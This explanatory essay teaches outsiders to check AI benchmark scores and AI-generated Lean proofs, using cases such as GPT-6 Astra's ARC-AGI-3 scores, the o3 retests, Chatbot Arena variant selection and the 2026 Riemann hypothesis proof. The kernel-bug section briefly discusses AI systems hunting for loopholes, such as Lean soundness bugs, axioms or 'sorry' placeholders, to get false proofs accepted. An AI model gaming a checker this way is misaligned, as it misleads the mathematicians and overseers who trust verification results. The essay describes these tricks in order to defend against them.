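Green (2026), in *Deconstructing AI Hype*, argues that correcting inaccurate claims is the wrong response to hype. He thinks hype matters because it helps the AI industry gain money and power and spread its products before the public has had a say. He recommends undermining the legitimacy of the people who promote AI and organising to pursue alternatives, rather than teaching the public more about the technology. He has a point about the limits of fact-checking, since residents can understand a benchmark and still have no vote on a new data centre in their town. But people who organise against an AI product also need to know what it can do. If they assume that every impressive claim is false, they may be unprepared for a system that works.

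## How can an outsider check a benchmark score?

An outsider with access to a model can rerun the benchmark and compare the result with the published score. Without access, a reader can still work out how much of the score might be luck, whether extra attempts raised it, and which missing details matter most. A score that makes a model look bad needs the same checks.

### The test setup

In September 2026, OpenAI reported in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the new model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit behind the benchmark, recorded two scores for the same model, 99.9% and 62.7%. According to EconoTimes (2026), the scores came from different harnesses, the software that presents each task to a model and carries out the model's actions.

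GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in a standard harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9%, the result OpenAI highlighted, in a setup that ARC Prize calls a Provider Adapter. Both scores are correct. The 99.9% shows what Astra can do with better support, but the 62.7% is the fairer basis for comparing it with models that ran in the standard harness.

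Small changes to a prompt can also change a model's score. *AlienBench* (2026) asks language models to describe alien creatures and scores how unusual the creatures' features are. Rewording the request changes the scores, so the developers advise against comparing scores from different wordings.

Announced numbers can also change after publication. Fortune (2026) saved copies of OpenAI's Astra announcement and found that one score for a competitor, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, fell from 87.8% to 78% within three hours. The next day it was 83%. A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI said it always verifies results before publication and that adjustments between a draft and the final version are normal. That explains the draft figure but not the changes to the published page. It helps to save a dated copy of a score before checking it.

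### Two retests of o3

The best-known gaps between announced and independent scores involve o3, a model OpenAI previewed in December 2024 and released in April 2025. Newer systems have long since overtaken it.

| Benchmark | Preview, December 2024 | Released o3, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, difficult unpublished mathematics problems | Over 25%, in OpenAI's own test | About 10%, in Epoch AI's test |
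| ARC-AGI-1, puzzles with coloured grids | 75.7% with 6 samples per task; 87.5% with 1,024 | 41% on the low reasoning setting; 53% on medium |

Epoch AI created FrontierMath with funding from OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems. Earlier models had solved less than 2% of the benchmark's problems. When Mark Chen of OpenAI announced the 25% score, he said that it came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning the model could do a lot of computing before it answered. Attentive listeners had a warning, but no figure for how much computing the model used.

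*OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch published its retest on 18 April 2025. Epoch suggested three reasons for the gap. OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness, more computing power, or a different set of problems. Epoch's set had 290 problems, while an earlier version had 180. Another reason was that OpenAI had changed the model. Candid.Technology reports that Wenda Zhou of OpenAI described the released o3 as tuned for cost and speed.

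The ARC-AGI case is clearer because ARC Prize ran the tests itself both times. Its December scores were accurate, but they were for a system that the public never received. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists the differences that OpenAI confirmed. The released o3 was a different model, handled images as well as text, had less computing power available and was tuned for use in a chatbot. OpenAI had also trained the preview, but not the released model, directly on ARC-AGI-1 tasks.

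ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the o3 run that scored 87.5% used 172 times as much computing as the one that scored 75.7%. At the retail prices ARC Prize later applied, the higher-scoring run cost about $4,560 per task. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per task.

Missing answers can distort a retest as well. The released o3, on its high reasoning setting, answered only 37 of 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks and got 82% of those right. That is about 30 tasks, so the score is 82% if the tester ignores the missing answers and about 30% if the tester counts them as wrong. ARC Prize kept the result off its leaderboard because o3 tended to finish the easier tasks.

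The o3 retests do not show that companies usually inflate their scores. Epoch AI also compared the scores developers reported on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with its own results for models released between 2023 and 2025. Most matched closely, and Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation was rare. But GPQA is multiple-choice, which leaves developers less room to vary the setup than FrontierMath does.

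The old scores also don't show how well current models perform. Epoch later added a much harder set of problems to FrontierMath, called Tier 4, on which the best model scored about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, which OpenAI rounds to 98%. In *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, henry (2026) reported for the Chinese outlet QbitAI that Astra also solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning the best scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish between stronger models.

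### Sampling error

The questions in a benchmark are a sample of those its makers might have asked, so a model's score depends partly on chance. The standard error, √(p(1−p)/n), is much larger on a short test than it was for Larkmoor's 200 questions. If a model answers 24 of 30 questions correctly, or 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30), or about 7 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so the model's success rate on questions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 66% to 94%.

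Adding questions shrinks the standard error slowly, because halving it takes four times as many questions. With 120 questions and the same 80% score, the standard error is still 3.7 points.

The formula can also rule out luck. If OpenAI tested o3 on the 180-problem version of FrontierMath, its score of 25% had a standard error of about 3.2 points. Epoch's score of 10% on 290 problems had a standard error of about 1.8 points. The standard error of the difference is √(3.2² + 1.8²), or 3.7 points, and the 15-point gap is about four times that. Chance alone would almost never produce such a gap, so the model, the setup or the difficulty of the problems must have differed.

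The formula is unreliable for scores near 0% or 100%. If a model answers all 30 questions correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model could never fail. It is better to ask which failure rates would make a perfect score unlikely. A model that fails 10% of the time would still get all 30 right with probability 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. A perfect score on 30 questions is therefore good evidence that the failure rate is below about 10%, but poor evidence that it is below 1%.

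All these calculations assume that the questions are independent. If a benchmark contains ten versions of the same question, a model that misunderstands one will probably fail all ten, so they provide less information than ten independent questions would. Models can also answer the same question differently each time. Testers can average several runs to reduce that variation, but averaging doesn't correct for an unrepresentative choice of questions.

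### One success or many

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1−(1−p)^k. A model that succeeds 30% of the time fails eight times in a row with probability 0.7⁸, or about 6%, so it has about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. The chance that all k attempts succeed is p^k, which falls as k grows.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success, if each has a 30% chance | Chance that all succeed, if each has a 97% chance |
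|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 97% |
| 2 | 51% | 94% |
| 4 | 76% | 89% |
| 8 | 94% | 78% |

Pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. This is a reasonable way to score tasks where somebody can easily recognise a correct answer. If the proof checker Lean accepts one of eight attempted proofs, the seven failures waste only time and money. But a person who asks for tax advice eight times and gets eight different replies may be unable to tell which is right.

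The formula can also overstate what extra attempts achieve. A model that averages 30% on a benchmark might have a 30% chance on every question, or it might always solve the same three questions in ten and never solve the rest. In the second case, its score after eight attempts is still 30%. An outsider needs the results for individual questions to tell the two cases apart.

For many jobs, a model has to be right every time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, an original and three close variants. The researchers asked each question repeatedly and gave a model full credit for a family only if it was consistently right across attempts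 and variants.

The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try but averaged only 85.8% by the stricter measure. The best of them reached 92.4%, and Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, identifies it as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Across all 18 models, the gap between solving a family at least once and solving it consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Questions about images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less on those than on text.

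These figures probably overstate how often AI fails on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues were searching for weak spots. They kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, and they wanted each failure to look absurd. Frieder and Hart also searched for a weak spot when they picked Tsumura's problem from more than 300 others. Still, there is a real gap between succeeding once and succeeding consistently, and a company that reports only single-try scores leaves it out.

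### Picking the best of many variants

Chatbot Arena is a website where users ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that estimates each competitor's strength from its wins, its losses and the strength of its opponents. A 100-point lead means that users should prefer the higher-scoring model in about 64% of votes.

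Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. Meta had another 16 on the site's separate leaderboard for images.

Testing many variants inflates the best score even if all of them are equally good. Each measured score is the true score plus a random error that roughly follows a bell curve. A single variant has about a 2.3% chance of scoring more than two standard errors too high. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 27 variants does so is 1−(1−0.023)²⁷, or about 47%.

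The average size of the largest error, measured in standard errors, is

∫ z · 27 · φ(z) · Φ(z)²⁶ dz ≈ 2.0

Here φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the chance that an error is smaller than z. The factor of 27 is there because any of the 27 variants can have the largest error, and Φ(z)²⁶ is the chance that the other 26 errors are all smaller. The highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants is therefore expected to score about two standard errors too high. In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, the Arena's 95% margins were about ±20 points, so a standard error was about 10 points and the winner's score would be about 20 points too high.

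In that experiment, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model without telling the site. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. When they submitted two different versions of a larger model, the scores were 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The size of the advantage in practice is less certain. The researchers also simulated variants that differ in quality, but the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

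Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena, and they disclose this. Their interest in the outcome does not affect the arithmetic, which any reader can repeat.

Trying several variants is a normal part of developing a product. If the variants differ, the winner is probably better than average, and customers benefit. But the winner's score is still too high on average. A simple remedy is to test the winner again with new votes, because luck in the first test does not carry over to the second. Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena publish the score of every variant and limit how many a company can test at once, for example to three.

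Customers also need to know whether they can use the variant that got the high score. The Arena did not guarantee that they could. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former AI chief, as saying that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Each score could therefore be accurate without any single model having achieved them all.

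A company can select among benchmarks in the same way, by running many and announcing the best results. EconoTimes points out that OpenAI reported no score for Astra on GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of professional tasks. The omission is a good reason to ask for the score, though it does not prove that Astra did badly.

### Contamination

Contamination is hard for an outsider to detect directly because companies rarely publish their training data. Testers instead look for questions that a model cannot have seen.

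Held-out questions are the most common defence against training on a benchmark's problems. After OpenAI announced o3's FrontierMath score, it emerged that the company had access to many of the problems and their solutions. *'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) quotes Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI as saying that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them. Epoch also had a set of problems that OpenAI had not seen. Outsiders can't easily verify a verbal promise, but a much lower score on the unseen problems would be evidence that OpenAI had broken it.

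ARC Prize's results for the o3 preview let an outsider compare scores on public and unpublished tasks. On the cheaper setting, the preview scored 82.8% on 400 public tasks and 75.7% on 100 unpublished ones. Chance could easily explain the 7-point gap, because its standard error is nearly 5 points. The model might also have seen some of the public tasks, or the two sets might differ slightly in difficulty.

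OpenAI had openly trained the o3 preview on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training set. This is allowed, and it is not contamination, because the tasks in that set were not in the test. But it makes comparisons with models that had no such training less fair, and ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3 without it.

Held-out questions are safest the first time they are used, because a company may see them as soon as a tester sends them to its servers. Keeping them secret also prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes. As a compromise, Kelly and colleagues published about 20% of their questions and kept the rest private.

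An outsider can test a model on questions written after its training ended, without relying on the questions being secret. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) compared models on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for school students. The models did worse on the 2025 edition, although the human contestants did better on it. This suggests that some 2024 questions were in the training data. It does not prove it, because each year's two exams contain only 30 questions in total, and questions that are easier for people are not always easier for models.

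Using unsolved problems gives more protection against leaks, because there is no known answer to leak. For example, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models 68 Erdős problems, all of which were open in August 2026, according to Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*. When a model succeeds, testers still have to search the literature for an earlier solution, as the October 2025 episode showed.

An outsider can alter a benchmark's questions to test whether a model has learned a method or memorised the answers. In an accounting exam, a tester could change the amounts, reorder the facts or add an irrelevant invoice. A model that can do the calculation should still get the answer right, while one that has memorised the original may repeat the old total. The tester has to check that the new version is no harder, perhaps by giving both versions to people.

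None of these defences detects whether a developer has trained a model on questions that resemble the test. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena. When they raised the share of Arena data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark built from similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. A tester would need questions from another source to reveal the problem, because the model had also become better at answering new questions from Arena users.

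### What the score measures

A score can pass all the checks described so far and still not support the claim that a company bases on it. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 benchmarks for language models. More than half either used a disputed definition of the ability they were meant to measure or didn't define it. Slightly less than half came with no argument or evidence that they measured it. Branford and Kraft's conclusion that many benchmarks are largely useless or misleading goes too far, because a benchmark can be informative even if its makers never explained why. But readers often have to judge for themselves whether a benchmark measures what it is meant to.

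An outsider can check whether success on a benchmark carries over to a different test of the same ability. ARC Prize called the o3 preview's performance a breakthrough in adapting to new tasks, but warned that the model was not AGI and might score below 30% on the next version of the benchmark, ARC-AGI-2. The released o3 scored below 3% on it. ARC-AGI-2 uses the same format as its predecessor and is still easy for people, so what o3 had learned did not extend very far.

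Comparisons with people need similar care. In *AlienBench*, participants recruited online scored lower than the worst model. Language models may be more inventive than people, but the participants may also have put little effort into a small paid task, or the benchmark may reward strangeness more than imagination. An outsider can't tell which explanation is right from the score alone.

"The best model" is an even vaguer claim, because the answer depends on which tests count. OpenAI introduced Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave it 61 points on an index that combines many tests, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and five fewer than Claude Fable 5.1. Epoch AI's index put Astra first with 166 points, ahead of Fable 5.1 with 164 and Sol with 162. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software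 engineering* breaks the Epoch result down by subject and shows that Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Neither index is wrong, and a mathematician and a programmer could sensibly choose different models from the same results, though both would learn more from a trial on their own work.

### Checking a claim of failure

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which reported that reasoning models suffer "a complete accuracy collapse" when puzzles become complex enough. These models write out long chains of thought before they answer. Newspapers covered the paper widely, and some critics of AI treated it as proof that the models could not reason.

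Shojaee and colleagues chose puzzles because they could adjust the difficulty and check every move by computer. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ−1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and eight need 255. In the river-crossing puzzle, actors and their agents share a small boat, and an actor may be with another actor's agent only if their own agent is also present. The researchers usually ran each model 25 times on each puzzle size.

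"The Illusion of Thinking" reported that ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on easy puzzles, reasoning models did better on harder ones, and both failed on the hardest. Near the point of failure, the reasoning models began to write less as the puzzles got harder, although they had room to continue. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi did not help.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within days, in a comment written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus. He made three main objections:

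- **Impossible puzzles.** With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the river-crossing puzzle has no solution. Apple's team had counted the models' answers to these puzzles as failures.
- **Output limits.** A model has to write out every move, at about ten tokens (words or word fragments) per move, and some models said they were stopping to keep the answer short.
- **Format.** When Lawsen asked for a short computer program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, several models succeeded. He acknowledged that he had run too few trials for a firm result.

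The objection about impossible puzzles was correct. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the river puzzles with six or more pairs, though they wrote only that these were "less suitable" for testing planning. They pointed out that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and that the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves.

The objection about output limits is right only for the largest towers. The models could write up to 64,000 tokens. Thirteen disks need 8,191 moves, or about 82,000 tokens, and the revised paper leaves out everything above 12 disks. But eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens, and the models were already failing there, typically at around move 40. Lawsen corrected an error in his first calculation and conceded that the failures came well before the limit. He then argued that the models were ending their answers before they ran out of tokens,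 which does not explain an illegal move near the beginning.

Long answers also give a model more chances to make a mistake, so a sharp drop in the score need not mean a sudden loss of ability. The puzzle takes at least 31 moves with five disks and 255 with eight. If a model solves the five-disk puzzle 95% of the time and is equally reliable on every move, it has about a 66% chance of solving the eight-disk puzzle (0.95 raised to the power 255/31). Apple's team found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, but that almost all the solutions it considered were wrong with eight or more. A small, constant error rate per move would not produce such a steep fall.

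In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated both tests with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. To avoid long answers, they asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and often moved disks back and forth endlessly.

The river-crossing result changed when the researchers used only solvable puzzles. The model then reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. The number of pairs was therefore a poor measure of difficulty. Each result comes from only ten trials of one model, so even a perfect score is compatible with a failure rate of about 25%.

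The evidence supports only the claim that several reasoning models of early 2025 made mistakes when they had to carry out a long procedure without tools. Apple's experiments did not provide the evidence from later models and other tasks needed to support its broader suggestion of "fundamental barriers" to reasoning.

Lawsen and Shojaee's team at Apple also disagreed about what the test should measure. Shojaee's team rejected the use of programs because it wanted to know whether a model could follow the steps itself, as a teacher might ban calculators from an exam. Lawsen thought a model that writes a correct program has shown that it understands the method. The program is also enough for a customer who only needs the puzzle solved.

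## How can an outsider check a proof found by AI?

An outsider can check a proof without access to the AI that found it. If the proof is written in Lean, a computer can check it even when it is too long for anyone to read. A person still has to confirm that the theorem in the Lean code is the one announced, because the code may prove something narrower or easier.

Proofs millions of lines long are a recent development. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its AI wrote in 11 days.

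### Buzzard's four questions

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, has published four questions to ask when somebody says that Lean has checked an AI's proof. They appear in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a November post on his blog, Xena.

1. Does the formal statement, the theorem as written in Lean, match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors?
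3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

To illustrate the first question, Buzzard wrote a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The real theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. His Lean version reads:

∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n

In words, the statement is that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. This is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ and 0³ + 5³ = 5³ are counterexamples. Requiring a, b and c to be greater than 0 fixes the statement.

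Lean compiles the faulty version because a statement can be well formed and still be false. It would reject any attempted proof, so someone would soon notice this mistake. A mistake that makes the theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose a programmer required n to be at least 3 and accidentally also required it to be less than 3. No number meets both conditions, so there would be no counterexamples, and Lean would accept a very short proof of a statement labelled "Fermat's Last Theorem".

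A Lean expert can spot Buzzard's error in seconds, but some statements are much longer. Google DeepMind keeps a collection of formal statements of open problems. A proposed entry for the Hodge conjecture, a famous question in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions to state the conjecture. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what Axiom's statement means. Many of these definitions describe the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked those carefully.

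He thinks the best evidence that Axiom's statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. If a definition on the list were wrong, the list would probably omit the real group, and the theorem would be false and so impossible to prove. That reasoning doesn't rule out an error that lets extra groups onto the list, so somebody should still read the definitions.

The reader does not need to be an expert in Lean. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, estimates that about ten hours of classes taught him enough to check that AI had stated his own theorems correctly in Lean. He already knew exactly what those theorems were supposed to mean, but an outsider to his field would not.

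Compiling a large proof requires a large computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, he first put the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because unfamiliar code could in theory delete his files. His machine then ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the code until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

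The third question is necessary because a theorem can look right while code elsewhere has changed what one of its words means. An author can also add an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof, or use the placeholder "sorry" to leave a gap in the proof.

A program called comparator guards against these tricks. The outsider writes the theorem in a separate file, the "challenge", using only definitions they trust. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox and exports it to a plain file that cannot run code. According to Lean's page for the program, a successful run guarantees that the submission proves the same statement as the challenge, uses only the axioms the outsider permits, and passes the kernel's check. The guarantee depends on the sandbox being secure and the kernel being correct. Lean's manual calls comparator the "gold standard" but recommends it only for high-risk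 cases, such as competitions with large rewards.

### The kernel bugs of 2026

A bug that lets Lean's kernel accept a false theorem is called a soundness bug. It can be serious because one false theorem can be used to prove any other. If Lean accepted a proof that 0 = 1, anyone could multiply both sides by a − b and conclude that a = b for any two numbers. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, published a post-mortem on a soundness bug in August 2026. Some people concluded that a Lean check is weak evidence that a proof is correct, since AI systems often look for loopholes and might find another such bug.

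Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) that users had found very few soundness bugs for years, but that AI models became very good at finding them in 2026. For a short time, reports of these bugs rose for Lean's kernel, other programs that check Lean proofs, and rival proof languages. Breitner had not seen an AI exploit such a bug without being asked to, only publicity stunts designed to look as if one had. He has an interest in defending Lean and could have missed an exploit, but people who work on Lean would be among the first to hear of one.

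Lean's developers responded by encouraging people to write more checkers, and a public comparison site now lists 36. They began simplifying Lean's logic to make checkers easier to write. Breitner also built con-leche, a checker that comes with a mathematical proof of its reliability.

Several checkers are better than one because a bug in one is unlikely to be in another that different people wrote in a different programming language. But they could all share a mistake if Lean's logic were flawed. Breitner wanted to rule that out by translating Lean into set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. On 30 July he asked Claude to modify an existing checker, nanoda, to treat every Lean expression as a set. Whenever the checker treated two expressions as equal, it would also have to prove that the corresponding sets were equal.

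That version handled a large part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, but it was too slow to be practical because it had to justify every step of every proof. Con-leche instead relies on a single proof that the checker as a whole is reliable. This proof shows that con-leche cannot accept a false theorem as long as set theory is consistent, which most mathematicians already assume.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

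Con-leche was only just ready when it faced its most important test. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann's 1859 hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part ½.

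Alpöge and Claude have proved the Riemann hypothesis, but there were good reasons for caution. Somebody announces a proof every year, and almost all are wrong (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Alpöge published no paper, only a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean. Within a day, outsiders had found favourable answers to all four of Buzzard's questions.

Two of the outsiders published detailed records of their checks. Andrew Sutherland of MIT posted his results on the day of the announcement, in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished a separate set of checks the next day and describes them in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026).

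| Buzzard's question | Evidence for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match? | The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Sutherland, Rubinstein and dozens of other people compiled it |
| Does it prove that statement? | Comparator and con-leche's comparison mode both matched the theorem to Mathlib's version |
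| Does it exploit a kernel bug? | Lean's own kernel, nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche, con-ron and other checkers accepted it |

Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short enough to read. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor equal to −2(n + 1) for some natural number n, then the real part of s is ½. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so n + 1 starts at 1 and the formula correctly gives −2, −4, −6 and so on. The statement excludes s = 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere.

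Sutherland compiled all 175,187 files without errors and confirmed that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. Nanoda took about 28 minutes to check the exported proof on 80 processor threads, and con-leche took just over three minutes on 64.

Some checks did not work the first time. Five files exceeded lean4lean's default time limit but passed when Sutherland raised it. Older versions of con-leche and con-ron could not handle one construction in the proof, so they gave no verdict. Sutherland listed these problems alongside the successes and noted which checks were still running, including comparator, which had matched the statements but had not finished checking the proof.

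On 21 November, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), the people who maintain Lean and its library declared "full confidence" in the proof. They certified that both the statement and the proof were correct, and reported that comparator and several more checkers had now confirmed the proof. Sutherland's and Rubinstein's checks also cover the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function.

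Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, an Anthropic product, so a sceptic might not want to rely on their reports alone. Sutherland posted the exported proof with instructions, so the sceptic can repeat the check by running con-leche on a machine with about 50 gigabytes of memory. Most laptops have less memory than that, but many university departments own such a machine.

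The checks did not cover the rest of Alpöge's announcement. His note said he was releasing only Lean code because written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. People repeated the figure as fact, including Häggström (2026), who called the length "monstrous" in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*. On 23 November Alpöge wrote on X that the number was a joke. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reported that he had expected mathematicians to see the humour (*黎曼猜想「25萬頁證明」竟是玩笑！Anthropic數學家道歉、澄清研究成果無誤*, 2026).

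Alpöge apologised for the confusion. Le Fil IA's French summary, *« C'était une blague »* (2026), adds that he called his code "full of garbage" while pointing out that it compiles, and that he quoted Terence Tao's advice not to put jokes in scientific papers. The joke doesn't affect the proof, since none of the checkers used the page count. But the page count was the only figure in the story that outsiders couldn't check, and it spread for three days.

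### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October 2026, six weeks before the Riemann proof, OpenAI published hundreds of results at once in a public repository. Outsiders have checked them much less thoroughly than that proof. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the results to an unreleased internal model and puts the average effort at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time per result.

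The repository contained 722 manuscripts about 372 problems. Reports of the size of the release vary because some people count manuscripts and others count problems. The figures below come from the repository, as reported in Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) and Buzzard's post.

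| What is counted | Number | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Problems the model attempted | About 4,000 | Leech and colleagues, 10 October |
| Problems with a result | 372 | Retraction Watch, 8 October |
| Problems OpenAI described as fully solved | 63% of the 372 | Leech and colleagues, 10 October |
| Problems with a complete Lean proof | 42% of the 372 | Leech and colleagues, 10 October |
| Theorems with some Lean code | 290 | Buzzard, 12 November |
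| Theorems whose code omits the paper's main theorem | About 38 of the 290 | Buzzard, 12 November |
| Manuscripts withdrawn | 3 of 722 | Retraction Watch, 8 October |

The model produced a result for about 9% of the problems it attempted. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing the attempts as well as the successes, which few companies do. It also promised to add Lean code as it became available, which may be why Buzzard's November count is higher than the October one.

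OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts within a day. One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. None of the three had Lean code, which would have exposed the error. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI also repaired 14 other proofs, which they consider normal for new mathematics. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a very small share, but it reflects only the errors that somebody had found. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, quotes a warning in the repository that some of the results without Lean proofs "could have issues".

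It is harder for a reader to notice the problem with the 38 theorems whose code omits the main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not the conjecture. Buzzard calls the corollary "already an impressive achievement". A Mathstodon user, theHigherGeometer (2026), believes that the code for the paper on the homotopy hypothesis, a question about the foundations of topology, also omits the main result.

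OpenAI never said that the code for these papers covered their main theorems, and Buzzard's impression is that it published before some of the Lean proofs were complete. Lean had not checked about one in eight of the main theorems that came with code, though a reader who sees that a paper "comes with Lean code" will naturally assume that Lean has checked its main result. Buzzard had no reason to think that the remaining proofs would fail his tests, but nobody had yet checked many of them.

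In December, OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that a space with the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere must also match the ordinary sphere in its finer, "smooth" structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample. A single counterexample is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also claim that there are infinitely many counterexamples, but a reader has to rely on the written proofs for that claim.

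### When the Lean proof and the paper differ

Even when the main theorem is in the code, Lean may have checked a different proof from the one in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found this in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as air and water move. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that a smooth flow can "blow up", or break down in a finite time, when an outside force acts on the fluid. It published a long paper and a Lean proof. (Who deserves credit for the result is a separate dispute.)

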